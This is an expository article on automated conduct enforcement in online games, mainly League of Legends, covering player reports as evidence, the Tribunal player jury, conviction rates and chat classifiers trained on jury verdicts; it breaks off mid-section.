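# Automated conduct enforcement in online multiplayer games: two decades of evidence on machines judging players

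## What games enforce, and how the work passed from staff to software

Conduct enforcement in online multiplayer games means detecting, judging and penalising what players do to one another in breach of the rules. In the 2000s operators did this mainly with staff and volunteers. Since about 2015 software has taken over a growing part of the work, starting with typed chat and moving on to speech and gameplay. At least one of the largest games now issues bans within minutes of a match.

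Scale explains much of the change. League of Legends, which Riot Games released in 2009, had 27 million players a day when Scientific American's *Can a Video Game Company Tame Toxic Behavior?* described its enforcement in 2016. At ten players to a match, that makes about 2.7 million matches a day even if everyone played only once. A research team at Riot was then reading chat logs from thousands of games a day, a small fraction of the total.

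### A match between strangers

League of Legends is a good standard case because its operator has published more about enforcement than most. Matchmaking software assembles two teams of five, largely from people who have never met. Each player controls one character, and a team wins by destroying the Nexus, a structure in the other team's base, according to Riot Games' *Welcome to the Rift*. The average match lasts about half an hour. Players collect gold by killing monsters and opponents and spend it on items that make their characters stronger, so a player who keeps dying also strengthens the other team. In ranked matches, the result also moves every player up or down a ladder measured in league points (LP).

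When a player quits, no substitute comes on, and the remaining four play against five. Riot Games' *LeaverBuster FAQ*, the help page for the software that penalises quitting, says this harms all nine other players, because teammates lose most of their chance of winning and opponents lose the fair contest they came for. A player who leaves takes a loss even if the team goes on to win, and habitual leavers face waiting times before each new match and then lockouts of up to two weeks. The same penalties apply to the other four, so they cannot leave without punishment when the fifth member quits or otherwise ruins the game.

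Team games force strangers to cooperate for half an hour, which produces a lot of anger. Players direct abuse at their own teammates more often than at opponents, according to research that Romhányi (2026) reviews in *Technologies of Social Safety and Moderation in Multiplayer Online Games*. When Jeffrey Lin, then Riot's lead designer of social systems, had his team sort chat lines into positive, neutral and negative, they found that about 1% of players were consistently abusive and produced only about 5% of the abuse. The rest came from people who behaved well most of the time. The figures are Riot's own and concern chat, so they may not hold for sabotage, but they imply that most of the players an enforcement system has to judge usually behave well, and that banning every habitual abuser would leave most of the abuse in place.

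### What counts as an offence

Players and researchers use the word toxicity for abusive communication and for deliberately spoiling other people's games. Romhányi applies it to behaviour ranging from insults to hate speech and the sexual exploitation of children. Toxicity is common. In surveys from 2023 that the dissertation cites, 76% of adults told the Anti-Defamation League, an American civil rights organisation, that they had experienced harassment in online games, and 43% of teenagers told the Pew Research Center that someone had harassed or bullied them while they played. Riot's figure is much lower because it measures the share of matches affected, while the surveys measure the share of people. In 2016 Lin put hate speech, death threats and other extreme abuse at 2% of all matches. At that rate, if matches are independent, someone who plays a hundred has about an 87% chance of encountering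 such abuse at least once.

Enforcement covers three groups of offences. Abusive communication is what people type, say or signal to each other, including slurs and threats. Sabotage, which players call griefing, means deliberately ruining a match, usually for one's own team. Its best-known form is inting, short for intentional feeding, which means repeatedly dying on purpose so that the opposing team grows stronger. Sabotage also includes going AFK ("away from keyboard"), which means being present in a match but not playing, and following a teammate around the map just to get in the way. Cheating is the use of forbidden software or exploits to gain an advantage, and operators pursue it with separate programs called anti-cheat.

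Some conduct falls between the groups. Riot Games' */dev* (2025) post on bots and boosters lists smurfing, in which a strong player enters weaker players' matches, alongside griefing and verbal abuse. But according to the same post, players may keep a second account as long as nobody else uses it and they do not lose on purpose to lower its rank.

The groups differ most in the evidence they leave. Abusive words stay in a log that others can read later, and cheating programs leave technical traces. Sabotage is harder to identify because it depends on intent, and a player who dies ten times on purpose can look much like one who dies ten times through lack of skill. Riot avoids judging intent when players quit. Its software penalises a player whose power failed the same way as one who stormed off, on the ground that the other nine players suffer equally. Penalties start with a warning and short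 delays so that accidents are punished only lightly.

### From report to appeal

An enforcement case begins when one player reports another through the game's interface, or when a detector automatically flags suspicious behaviour. A person or a program then judges the case. A guilty verdict leads to a penalty, ranging from a warning or a mute to a permanent ban. An appeal, if the operator allows one, may then reverse the penalty.

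Published accounts differ on who does the judging. *Account bans in online video games*, published in February 2026 by the industry's trade body, Video Games Europe, says that artificial intelligence flags abusive text and speech and human moderators make the final decision, though the process varies by game. Riot's own descriptions leave much less room for moderators. Riot Games' *New player reform system heads into testing*, which announced its 2015 chat system, describes software that checks that a report is not false, examines the case, decides whether the behaviour deserves punishment, and emails the offender the penalty and the relevant chat. The penalties for quitting need no report, and a player can clear them only by waiting or by playing the required number of games. The trade body's account is better read as a description of common practice than as a guarantee that a person has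 reviewed any particular ban.

Players who want to know how enforcement works in their game would naturally check its code of conduct, which sets out what the operator forbids, but few games have one. For *Analyzing Codes of Conduct for Online Safety in Video Games at Scale*, Jiang, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a program to search for codes across Steam, the largest shop for PC games. As of July 2025, it had found valid codes for 350 of 9,586 multiplayer games, or just under 4%. Companies often reuse a single text, so the 350 games share 261 documents. The share of players with a code to consult must be well above 4%, since games with codes had on average ten times as many reviews as the typical multiplayer game. The search also counted only stand-alone documents in English on official sites, and some operators put their conduct rules in the terms of service instead.

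Harassment, hate, inappropriate content and cheating each appear in more than 80% of codes of conduct in every genre the study compared. Sabotage appears in nine in ten codes for multiplayer online battle arenas, the genre that includes League, but in only about four in ten for sandbox games, where players build and explore. The battle arena group is small, and the true shares for sabotage are probably higher in both genres, because the program that sorted the passages was worst at recognising it.

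Codes of conduct give less space to procedure than to punishment. Among passages about inappropriate content, 13.4% also named a penalty and 5.9% described a means of reporting or detecting the offence. Many codes explain how to file a report, and many offer some channel for appeal, but Jiang and colleagues rarely found any account of how much evidence triggers a penalty, how the operator handles an open case, or whether similar cases end the same way. Operators have a good reason to omit some of this, because a published threshold shows offenders how far they can go. Riot Games' */dev* post of April 2025 on inting and griefing withholds the signals behind the company's sabotage detector for much the same reason. As a result, a banned player can usually learn which rule applied, but seldom how a person or system concluded that it had been broken.

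### From game masters to detectors

In the online worlds of the 2000s, game masters, who were staff or trusted volunteers, received players' complaints and punished offenders. Kerr, De Paoli and Keatinge (2014), in *Surveillant Assemblages of Governance in Massively Multiplayer Online Games*, studied three such worlds between 2008 and 2011. One of them, the fantasy game Tibia, was moving enforcement from people to software at the time. Its game masters were experienced players who worked unpaid, and other players accused some of them of bias. In early 2009 the developer, CipSoft, began using a detection tool to handle cases of automated play and told players that complaints about the tool's bans were in vain. The volunteers still handled other offences, such as bad language, until August 2010, when CipSoft announced that it no longer needed them.

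Consoles relied instead on players to rate one another. On the Xbox 360, players could give each other a thumbs up or down after each round. The votes produced a star rating that could also influence whom a player met next, according to *Xbox 360*, Shimpi's (2005) report from the E3 trade show. Microsoft's *Xbox Live Online Gaming Community Doubles in Just One Year* listed the score as part of the Gamercard, the short profile that other players see. In 2013, Xbox Wire's *No More Cheats or Jerks* announced that the company was replacing the survey with an algorithm. It also used how often others muted or blocked a player, and it sorted players into green, yellow and red.

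Player juries came in 2011 with Riot's Tribunal, in which volunteers read the chat logs of reported players and voted on whether to punish them. Its weakness was slow feedback. Scientific American reported that notices explaining a penalty could arrive two weeks to a month after the offence, while MIT Technology Review reported that players waited up to a week for feedback before automation.

Automated chat penalties based on machine learning followed in 2015. Riot trained a classifier, a program that assigns behaviour to a category such as abusive or acceptable, and promised a verdict within fifteen minutes of a game's end. Riot ran the first test in North America and said its staff would check the first few thousand cases by hand, according to PC Gamer's *League of Legends introduces automated 'player reform' system*. Monitoring of voice chat spread from about 2022 to 2023, and by 2026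 Video Games Europe was saying that many companies scan speech.

Sabotage, which depends on the player's intention, was the last offence to pass from staff to software. In spring 2025 Riot introduced a much wider automatic detector, which it expected to increase the number of players banned each day for ruining games about tenfold, and later that year it reported that this had happened. In 2026 Riot extended bans for severely abusive chat from the chat box to the game itself, so players who make threats or use hate speech can no longer simply queue for another match (Riot Games, */dev* post on severely abusive chat). In May, *League of Legends Patch 26.10 Notes* (Haas and Earnest, 2026) described a vote that lets a team end a match once the system has confirmed severe disruption by one of its members, who then receives a ban. By July, detection software was closing about 2,000 lobbies a day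 in which players were choosing their characters before a match, Riot's designers told reporters in Seoul (Inven Global, *'LoL' Autofill Matchmaking Hits 91%, Dodge Rate Drops to 3%*, 2026).

### The vocabulary of error

A tenfold rise in bans shows that a detector is active, but not how many of the bans were deserved. Riot's statements on this are vague and give no numbers. It tested its sabotage detector on live games until false positives were "low", and in the 2026 patch notes it promised "fewer" of them from a new text model. A few terms make it possible to ask for the right number.

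A false positive is an innocent player or harmless act that a detector flags as an offence, such as a beginner who dies ten times through inexperience and is banned for inting. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the detector wrongly flags. If it flags 5 of every 1,000 honest players, the rate is 0.5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real offences, so if 90 of 100 banned players really were saboteurs, precision is 90%. A detector can have a low false positive rate and still have low precision, because precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common the offence is among all the cases examined. Lin's estimate that extreme abuse occurred in 2% of games is a base rate. The rarer the offence, the more innocent cases there are for each guilty one, and the more easily even a small false positive rate can make a large share of bans mistaken.

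Of the players whom Riot told only what kind of behaviour had got them punished, half did something that warranted another punishment within three months. Like every published figure of this sort, this 50% recidivism rate counts only the repeat offences that people or software detected. MIT Technology Review reports that Riot considers players reformed if they avoid further penalties for a period of time, but players can do that without behaving any better. They can switch to an alternate account or disguise abuse to get it past the filter. Within a minute of trying League of Legends for the first time, Scientific American's reporter saw a homophobic slur with spaces between its letters, probably for that purpose.

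## Player reports as evidence

Most conduct enforcement starts with what players choose to report. In 2021, players of Riot's games filed about 240 million reports a month. According to Riot Games' *An Update on Player Dynamics*, every employee would have had to review about six reports a minute all year, doing nothing else, to keep up. Software therefore handles nearly all of them, and how much it should rely on them depends on how strong a single report is as evidence.

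### What a report records

A report in League of Legends identifies the accused player and the match, and includes one or more categories of offence and an optional comment. According to Riot Games' reporting guide, players can report anyone they have played with or against in their last 20 games. They can do so during character selection, during the match, on the results screen, or from the match history for up to five days. Players can change a report they file during the match until the match ends, and only the final version counts. The accused cannot find out who filed it. Riot asks for comments that describe conduct, such as that the player died once at five minutes and then ran down the middle lane for the rest of the match.

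A report's category records the reporting player's impression of what went wrong, and the operator still has to decide whether anyone broke a rule. In 2013 the League of Legends menu had ten categories, and each report could carry only one. One category was "unskilled player", though lack of skill breaks no rule. Riot Games shortened the list in late 2015 and allowed up to three categories per report. In 2025 it added "Rank Manipulation" for suspected boosting, in which a strong player raises someone else's rank. When smurfing appeared in the menu in 2026, players wondered whether Riot now banned second accounts. According to Sheep Esports, Drew Levin, who directs product management for League, answered that the descriptions only help players choose the category closest to their concern.

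### Trigger, weight and label

The simplest use of a player report is to trigger a review. In League, one report is enough to start an automatic one, and ticking extra categories does not give the report more weight. In 2015 Riot also required a report before punishing a player. According to Riot Games' *Reports* (2015), nobody received a penalty on game data alone, and the system treated a game without complaints as one in which no one had a bad time. Under that rule, abuse that nobody reported went unpunished, even when it was plain in the chat log.

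Reports are also weighed together with other evidence. Riot's 2015 system compared them with the chat, the match statistics and data from the accused player's earlier games. If it found no case against the player, it stored the report for the next time somebody complained. Riot's current guide also lists as factors the time between complaints and how often the same reason recurs. Another system, which Riot described in 2022, looks for players who get far more reports than average over many games but whom its detectors don't flag. It covered only chat and voice at first, and Riot was extending it to gameplay and offensive names.

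By 2025 Riot was describing reports as supporting evidence. Matt Leung-Harrison, League's lead gameplay designer, who posts as Phroxzon, wrote in May that reports "don't do anything by themselves" but make the system more likely to detect an offence or escalate a penalty (reprinted in Twogpedia's *Riot Games Reveals Details of Punishment System*, 2025). This is compatible with the guide if a report can open a case but cannot decide it. In another post, quoted in Marchoude's *Phroxzon encourages players to report bad behavior*, he says reports also help Riot investigate players whom many people report but no detector has flagged.

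The third use of reports is as labels, examples marked as offences for building or testing a detector. Leung-Harrison wrote that Riot will check each new detector against the players named in past reports. This makes sense because Riot has few other records of offences its software missed, but the check will repeat the reporters' mistakes. A detector may agree with reporters because both confuse poor play with sabotage, and a kind of offence that nobody reports will not appear in the test. *Flag and Flaggability in Automated Moderation* (Kou and Gui, 2021), a qualitative study of League, found players who distrusted the report button but still used it for their own ends, so what they reported diverged from actual toxicity.

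### Who reports, and whom

Riot no longer publishes individual reports, but for a few years outsiders could read many of them through the Tribunal, its player jury. *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (Kwak, Blackburn and Han, 2015) uses 10.9 million of these reports, collected in April 2013. They came from 6 million League matches and concerned 1.46 million players on the North American, Western European and South Korean servers.

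Few witnesses reported the behaviour. The mean was about 1.8 reports per match and the median was 1, although at least four teammates, and often all nine other players, had been exposed to it. Kwak and colleagues connect this with the bystander effect, the tendency of people in a group not to help a victim. Intentional feeding drew the most reports, at 2.1 per match, and offensive names the fewest, at 1.6. These averages overstate how readily people report, because the data include only matches with at least one report.

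Opponents seemed much more likely to report a player when asked. Players whose teammate is feeding sometimes ask the other team to report the teammate, though that team benefits from the sabotage and has little reason to complain. In 580,480 cases of feeding or assisting the enemy, Kwak and colleagues checked whether the word "report" appeared in the chat that both teams can see. When it did, the odds that an opponent filed a report were 16.37 times as high. They describe this as a 16-fold rise in probability, but it is a rise in odds. If opponents reported 5% of saboteurs unprompted, for example, an odds ratio of that size would imply about 46% after a request, a ninefold rise in probability. Some of the increase is probably not due to the request, since players are most likely to ask when the sabotage is blatant, and blatant sabotage draws reports anyway.

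Kwak and colleagues concluded that games should encourage reporting. Riot now tells players not to ask others in the match to report someone, because constant demands disrupt the game and may get the person making them reported. A report made at another player's request is also weaker evidence than a spontaneous one, because it partly repeats that player's judgement.

Teammates filed most of the reports. In Western Europe, about 200,000 matches had reports of assisting the enemy from teammates only, 12,106 from opponents only and 44,927 from both. This is to be expected, since the offence harms the offender's own team and helps the other. Teammates also reported verbal abuse more often than opponents did. They did so throughout the period, so Riot's decision to switch off chat between the teams by default in April 2012 does not seem to explain the difference.

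Offensive names were the exception. Everyone in a match sees them and they harm neither side's chances, yet 23,966 matches had reports from opponents only and 16,339 from teammates only. Kwak and colleagues take this as evidence of in-group favouritism, or leniency towards one's own side. The evidence is weaker than it looks because an offender has five opponents and four teammates, so equal willingness to report would produce a ratio of 1.25 to 1. Per player, opponents were only about 17% more likely to report. Some teammates may also have been friends who joined the match with the offender, but the dataset has no information on friendships.

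Kwak and colleagues expected Koreans to report feeding and assisting the enemy more than others did, because they thought a collectivist culture would take harm to the group more seriously. Korean teammates filed 1.75 reports per match for these offences, against 1.48 in North America. But Western Europeans, whom the researchers classed as individualist, filed 1.71, a negligible difference from Korea. The distinction between collectivist and individualist cultures therefore explains little of the gap between Korea and North America. Local norms do affect which words people report. Riot found that calling someone "bronze", a low rank, drew many reports in most regions, while in Korea even "silver" gave offence, and it adjusted its system for each region.

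Reported players also tend to have lost the match. Those accused of feeding or assisting the enemy had won fewer than 15% of the matches in which they were reported, even though the game's matchmaking aims to give each side an even chance. Sabotage makes a team more likely to lose, but losing also makes people look for someone to blame. Kwak and colleagues reasoned that if scapegoating were common, juries would pardon losers more often than winners. Juries pardoned 14% to 19% of the accused, depending on the region, but they pardoned losers less often than winners. This is some evidence against scapegoating, though the jurors could see how each player had performed and may have shared the reporters' bias.

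### What a sample of the accused leaves out

The Tribunal reviewed only players with more than a few hundred reports against them, so Kwak and colleagues had no data on players who were never reported or were reported only once. Their figures cannot show how often witnesses report innocent people, what share of offences goes unreported, or how likely a player is to be guilty after a first report. Juries convicted more than 80% of the accused, but that rate is very little evidence about players with a single report. The records were also anonymous, so the researchers could not follow anyone's conduct before or after the case.

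*Challenges in moderating disruptive player behavior in online competitive action games* (2024), a study by researchers at the California Institute of Technology and the publisher of Call of Duty, covers all players of Modern Warfare II in one week of February 2023. Players filed about one report for every four matches, and about 9% of them were reported at least once. Moderators reviewed 14% of the reports and found grounds for action in 8% of those.

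Riot's figures for text chat count games, not individual reports. In its 2022 update, it counted 120 million games across its titles with at least one text report, and 13 million of them (11%) led to a finding against someone. Neither figure cleanly measures how often reporters are right, because moderators may not have reviewed a random sample and Riot's text detector misses some abuse. Still, when the operators looked into complaints, they usually found nothing to punish. Many of the unfounded reports probably come from honest players who misread what they saw. In one example, from PC Gamer's *Over 60 percent of Call of Duty players reported for cheating*, most of the accused were on consoles, while nearly all the cheaters were on PCs.

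### How much one report proves

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 2% of players offend in a match, and that a witness reports 20% of offenders and 2% of innocent players. Among 10,000 players, the witness would report 40 of the 200 offenders and 196 of the 9,800 innocent players. Of the 236 reported players, 40 would be guilty, or about 17%. A single report therefore raises the chance of guilt from 2% to 17%, but the accused is still probably innocent.

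A second witness who behaves the same way and judges independently would also report 8 of the 40 offenders and about 4 of the 196 innocent players. Of these roughly 12 players with two reports, 8 are guilty, or 67%. A third independent report would raise that share to about 95%.

Each independent report multiplies the odds of guilt by the rate at which the witness reports offenders divided by the rate at which the same witness reports innocent players. With rates of 20% and 2%, each report multiplies the odds by 10. A 2% chance of guilt is odds of 1 to 49, so one report raises the odds to 10 to 49, and two raise them to 100 to 49.

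The multiplication is valid only if the witnesses judge independently. If the second report comes from a friend who always reports whomever the first witness reports, it adds no information, and the chance of guilt stays at 17%. Even if the friend copies only nine times in ten and otherwise judges independently, the second report raises it only to just over 17%. Repeated reports from one person are the extreme case of this dependence. In Call of Duty, only a player's first report against another counts, according to a notice on Blizzard's news site.

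Strangers can also make the same mistake. If a beginner's repeated deaths look deliberate to all four teammates, their four honest reports may be little stronger as evidence than one. The problem is smaller for chat, because reports can be checked against the log.

Silence, on the other hand, proves little. On the invented figures, four independent teammates would all fail to report 41% of offenders.

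### Discounting reporters and answering them

Some players report almost everyone. Their reports carry no information, because they report innocent people as often as guilty ones. In the May 2025 post, Leung-Harrison told players who "shotgun report" the whole enemy team every game that Riot could not use those reports and would trust their later ones less. Riot had already written in 2015 that it filtered out false reports and reduced the effect of later ones from consistently dishonest players.

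Neither post explains how Riot decides that a reporter is unreliable. If Riot counts how often its own detectors agree with a reporter, then a careful player who reports sabotage too subtle for the software will look unreliable. Leung-Harrison admitted that the detectors miss such cases. Players sometimes hear that Riot has punished someone they reported, but for a different match, because the software caught the offender only in that one.

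Leung-Harrison also assured players that "report brigading", in which a group reports the same person together, cannot get anyone banned. Discounting a group's reports is harder than discounting an individual's, because each member may have an honest record and the software would have to detect that their reports are not independent. Players who organise false reports try to exploit this difficulty.

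Riot tells reporters what happened partly because it needs a steady supply of good reports, and players stop filing them if nothing seems to happen. Leung-Harrison conceded that reporting seemed to have lost its value over the previous few years, and argued that notifying victims and bystanders helps to build trust in the system. According to Riot Games' *Improving Inting and Griefing Detection*, players had also told the company that they felt better when they knew their reports had worked. Since spring 2025, notices about sabotage have therefore named the offender. Riot also wants to reward successful reports, for instance by refunding ladder points. Its guide warns that Riot does not notify reporters of every penalty, so a report may have led to one even if the reporter hears nothing.

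### What players expect from a report

Yin, Shen and Xiao (2026), in *I Don't Have Faith in the Developers to Use My Feedback*, asked players what they hoped to achieve by reporting and whether they thought it worked. They surveyed 98 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and interviewed about 19 others recruited through their university, the University of British Columbia. Most interviewees were young and talked mainly about team games such as League of Legends, Overwatch and Valorant. Survey respondents rated statements from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning a strong motive or strong agreement.

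| Statement, shortened | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| I report to prevent future toxic behaviour and improve the game for others | 4.62 |
| I report to avoid negative behaviour in my own future games | 4.43 |
| I report to hold players accountable | 4.36 |
| I report to feel satisfaction or closure | 3.10 |
| My reports typically lead to the consequences I expect | 3.32 |
| I am typically satisfied with the outcomes | 3.39 |
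| I am motivated to keep reporting even if outcomes fall short | 3.93 |
| It is important to know whether the player faced punishment | 3.69 |
| If the player escaped punishment, I would want to know why | 3.79 |

Players are lukewarm about the results of reporting but keep doing it, since filing a report takes very little effort. One interviewee would report almost nobody if it meant filling in a form on a website, and another called the system "kind of a joke" because a few friends could use it together without any evidence. When reports are easy to file, witnesses name more offenders, but the operator also receives more reports that contain no useful information.

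The high scores for public-spirited motives should be discounted somewhat. Yin and colleagues suspect that respondents overstated their altruism, and the interviews support that suspicion. Participants mentioned revenge and catharsis as motives. One used to report people for fun after a defeat, and another admitted to reporting players who were just having a bad day. Everyone in the study had experience with reporting systems, so the study cannot explain why most witnesses in the League data stayed silent.

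The interviewees disagreed about what a report is for. Some thought a justified report should lead to punishment, and saw a lack of punishment as a sign that the system was broken. Others saw a report as one entry in a record that might matter later, which is closer to Riot's own description. All of them believed that more reports made punishment more likely. By the arithmetic above, this is true when the reports come from independent witnesses but not when they come from a group of friends.

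Feedback on their reports influenced whether players trusted the system. One player who received no notifications concluded that the operator did not take her reports seriously. A League of Legends player who did receive notifications compared them to a placebo because they did not reveal the punishment. Riot's 2025 notices name the offender, which addresses only part of that complaint.

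## Player juries and the classifiers trained on their verdicts

A report shows only that somebody complained, so someone has to check it. From May 2011 until early 2014, Riot had League of Legends players do some of this checking through an online jury called the Tribunal. Volunteers had cast 105 million votes there by March 2013. Riot later used the verdicts to help build its software for detecting abusive chat, so any mistake the juries made consistently could persist in the software after the Tribunal ended.

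### From reports to a verdict

A player came before the Tribunal only after a few hundred reports, spread over dozens of matches. The system then combined up to five of the reported matches, chosen at random, into one case. Voters saw each match's result and scoreboard, the full chat log, and the category and comments of each report, with the players' names removed, according to Blackburn and Kwak's *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* (2014). Reports for lack of skill, refusing to communicate or leaving the game did not go to the jury.

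The scoreboard showed only how a match ended, so a voter deciding whether somebody had died on purpose had only the chat for context. The files also left out chat from before and after the match. *Governance in League of Legends* (Kou and Nardi, 2014) draws on two years of fieldwork and 37 interviews with players. One player said he or she had been abusive only before and after matches, thinking nobody could see it. A Riot employee could see that chat and upheld the ban. In May 2012 Riot added more detail to the files, including the type of match and the items, gold and performance of the accused player's teammates.

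When the Tribunal opened, only players who had reached level 30, the highest level, and had never received a ban could vote. Two PC Gamer writers who tried it had to view each case for at least a minute and could judge three a day. By 2013 the minimum level was 20 and the daily limit was 20 cases. Voters could skip a case they found difficult. *Systems and Methods for User-Based Arbitration and Peer Review* (Mescon, Burdick and Cadwell, 2016), a Riot patent application whose text dates from March 2012, also proposed barring people from cases in which they were the accused or had filed the report.

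A simple majority decided the verdict. Kwak and colleagues put the number of voters at 100 to 150 per case, but dividing Riot's total of 105 million votes by the 1.46 million cases in the researchers' data gives about 72 per case.

Voters decided only whether to punish, and Riot set the penalty. A first conviction brought a warning or a short suspension, and repeated convictions could lead to a permanent ban. Punished players received a "reform card", a link to their case that they could show to others. Some posted theirs on Riot's forum and asked what they had done wrong. Riot's support staff audited the verdicts, according to MMOHuts' *League of Legends introduces the Tribunal*.

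### Paying voters to agree

At first, voters earned influence points, the currency that players spent on new characters. A vote was worth five points, or about two US cents by Blackburn and Kwak's conversion. Accounts differ on which votes earned points. MMOHuts reported that the points went to players who voted with the majority, and PC Gamer that they went to voters Riot agreed with. Riot Games' *Will Tribunal Return?* (2018) described a reward for each "successful" penalty, which would mean that votes to pardon earned nothing.

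Under any of these rules, a voter could do well by always choosing to punish. In North America, juries punished about 81% of the accused in the cases collected in 2013. Players in 2012 mentioned a limit of 15 cases a day. At that limit, someone who punished everybody would have earned about 61 points a day, and someone who matched the majority every time would have earned 75. The cheaper characters cost 450 points, so always matching the majority would have earned one about a day sooner. The one-minute minimum stopped people from clicking through cases quickly, but it could not ensure that they read them.

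It is unknown how many voters spammed "punish" for points. *New Tribunal Features* (Moobeat, 2012) reproduces Riot's announcement that it would end the reward, and several commenters on the post accuse others of doing this. Some who admit to voting for the points say they still tried to judge fairly, and one mentions going AFK between cases. Riot had better data, and Lin wrote that players who came to improve the community were the most accurate voters, while those who came only for points tended to be the least accurate. The announcement does not define accuracy. If it meant agreement with the verdict, Riot was scoring voters against a majority that included the people farming points.

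Riot stopped awarding points at the end of September 2012 and instead gave voters a page showing the outcome of their cases and a public ranking of the top 1,000 voters, with bonuses for a run of correct judgements. Lin called the change an experiment to see how many people would still vote and whether their accuracy would improve. It removed the incentive of earning points, but a voter trying to climb the ranking still had to guess what most others would choose.

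### What a majority can correct

Majority voting cancels out individual mistakes if voters make them independently. Suppose 101 people judge a case and each has a 60% chance of being right. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101−*k*), where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 101. Adding this up from *k* = 51 to *k* = 101 gives the chance that the majority is right, about 98%. With 11 voters it is only 75%. The Condorcet jury theorem describes this effect and is the main argument for asking many mediocre judges instead of one good one.

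The same calculation applies to mistakes that voters share. If a harmless habit, such as picking an unusual character, makes each voter 60% likely to punish an innocent player, a jury of 101 convicts that player about 98% of the time, and a larger jury does so even more often.

A real jury would face some easy cases and some that mislead most people. Suppose that voters are right 70% of the time on four cases in five and only 40% of the time on the fifth, which averages to 64%. If they were right 64% of the time on every case, the majority would be right 99.8% of the time. With this mix of cases, the majority is right only about 80% of the time, because it gets nearly all the easy cases right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong.

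Point farmers would have had a similar effect. Suppose 17 of the 101 voters always vote to punish and the other 84 are right 60% of the time. An innocent defendant would then get 17 votes to punish from the farmers and, on average, about 34 from the honest voters, which is just enough to convict. The risk of a wrongful conviction rises from about 2% to about 50%.

The Tribunal limited some sources of shared error. Voters could not talk to one another on the site and did not know who the accused was. But they all read the same file, including the reporters' accusations, and many discussed cases on Riot's forum. Kou and Nardi quote one player's statistics on which words led to punishment, and a reply from a new voter who had found them while looking up figures on the Tribunal. In that sample, juries punished 65% of players who had not used a particular racial slur, 87% of those who had used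 it once and all who had used it at least four times. The word "noob", an insult for a beginner, had a weaker effect, with the rate rising from 62% for players who never used it to about 85% for those who used it nine times or more. These figures probably reflect how voters felt about the words, but once they were published, new voters could also use them to decide how to vote.

The patent application proposed giving less weight to voters who often disagreed with the majority. This would reduce the influence of people who vote at random, but also of careful voters who recognise misleading cases. It would have little effect on people who always vote to punish, since they usually side with the majority. The application does not show whether Riot ever used the rule.

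### How often juries convicted

Published conviction rates for the Tribunal range from 51% to 94%. *Tribunal Celebrates 1 Year Anniversary* (Mowen, 2012) reprints two of Riot's figures. PCGamesN's *League of Legends tribunal study reveals 92.7% of summoners are punished* reports a count that a player made with a script after the Tribunal closed.

| Period | Punished | What the figure counts | Source |
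|---|---|---|---|
| Up to December 2011 | 94% | Players with enough reports to face the Tribunal | Riot, in Mowen |
| Up to May 2012 | 51% | Cases | Riot, in Mowen |
| Up to April 2013 | 81% in North America, 86% in Western Europe, 85% in Korea | All cases available on the three Tribunal sites | Kwak and colleagues |
| Before closure in 2014 | 92.7% | The last 100,000 North American cases | PCGamesN |

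The two Riot figures could both be right, because a player could face several cases. If juries convicted in 51% of cases, a player with four cases would have about a 94% chance of at least one conviction. But nothing suggests that the typical defendant faced four cases within seven months.

The 51% is harder to reconcile with the 2013 data. The Tribunal's first year accounted for 47 million of the 105 million votes cast by March 2013. If it accounted for the same share of cases and 51% of them ended in conviction, the overall conviction rate could not have exceeded 78%, even if juries had convicted everyone afterwards. The actual rate across the three regions was 84%. Either the first year's cases took far more votes each, or Riot calculated the 51% differently, perhaps by including cases that were still open.

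The 26% pardon rate that Kwak and colleagues mention is for spamming cases in Korea. It is the highest rate for any offence in any region and well above the overall rates, but they wrongly take it to mean that reviewers clear one accused player in four.

The player's count is the most relevant evidence on whether the points caused the high conviction rate. The last 100,000 cases probably all came after Riot had stopped rewarding votes with points. If farming points had been the main reason for the high rate, it should have fallen, but in North America it rose from 81% to 93%. However, the mix of cases may have changed, and the 81% figure combines votes from before and after the rewards ended. In 2015, Lin attributed the bias to the Tribunal showing voters only bad behaviour, which inclined them to punish. That effect would have persisted without the points. The penalties were mostly mild,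 since the most common was a first warning and only 1.1% of the accused received a permanent ban.

Juries in different regions also judged the same kinds of offence differently. In cases of offensive language and verbal abuse, Korean juries pardoned 17%, North American juries 14% and Western European juries 10%. For feeding and assisting the enemy, an "overwhelming majority" voted to punish in 48% of Korean cases, against 27% in North America and 24% in Western Europe, though Riot never published how large a majority counted as overwhelming. Kwak and colleagues attribute the regional differences to a Korean gaming culture in which players isolate the worst performer in a group, so that jurors sympathise with the person who complains about a bad teammate. That explanation fits both results, but differences in the cases could also produce them.

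### Agreement with staff

Lin said in a 2013 talk that the Tribunal and Riot's own staff agreed on about 80% of cases, and that the staff were less lenient. Since juries punished most of the accused, an 80% agreement rate is easy to reach. If juries punished 84% of the accused at random and staff punished 90% at random, they would still agree on 77% of cases. At that staff rate, a voter who punished everyone would agree with the staff 90% of the time. These comparisons assume that the staff reviewed typical cases. If they chose difficult ones, 80% is a better result than it looks.

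Even complete agreement between staff and voters would not prove the verdicts right, because staff who work from the same chat logs and scoreboards are likely to make some of the same mistakes, such as thinking a beginner's deaths were deliberate. Staff and voters can also disagree without either being mistaken, because some cases depend on what players are willing to put up with. Riot kept its rules vague on purpose, and a Tribunal designer told Kou and Nardi that the company used the verdicts partly to learn what behaviour players considered appropriate. One new voter asked the forum why anyone would report a player whose only offence was typing "gg noobs" ("good game, noobs") at the end of a match, and others explained that it was an insult to a beaten team. A majority vote is good evidence of what players consider insulting, almost by definition, but it cannot settle whether someone died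 on purpose, because that depends on what the person intended.

Khaw (2013), in *League of Legends*, quotes a forum post in which Lin wrote that Riot had tuned the system to minimise wrongful punishments, though some innocent players still received warnings or temporary bans. Lin added that since the player behaviour team had formed, it had not seen a well-behaved player convicted often enough to lose an account permanently, which he said took five trips to the Tribunal. Requiring several convictions protects players against unlucky verdicts, but less well against a style of play that looks like misconduct, because they would bring it to every match.

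### Predicting the jury

Blackburn and Kwak used the Tribunal's labelled cases to test whether software could predict the verdicts. They turned each of the same 1.46 million cases into 534 numerical features. Of the features they describe, 364 concern performance in the match, such as deaths, damage and gold. Another 28 concern the reports, including how many came from teammates and how many had comments, and 60 concern chat. They do not describe the other 82.

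The researchers measured the tone of the chat with a list of 1,034 English words that volunteers had rated from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant). For each player, they averaged the ratings of the listed words the player had typed. Punished players averaged 5.725 and pardoned players 5.779, a small gap that can still help when a program combines it with hundreds of other clues.

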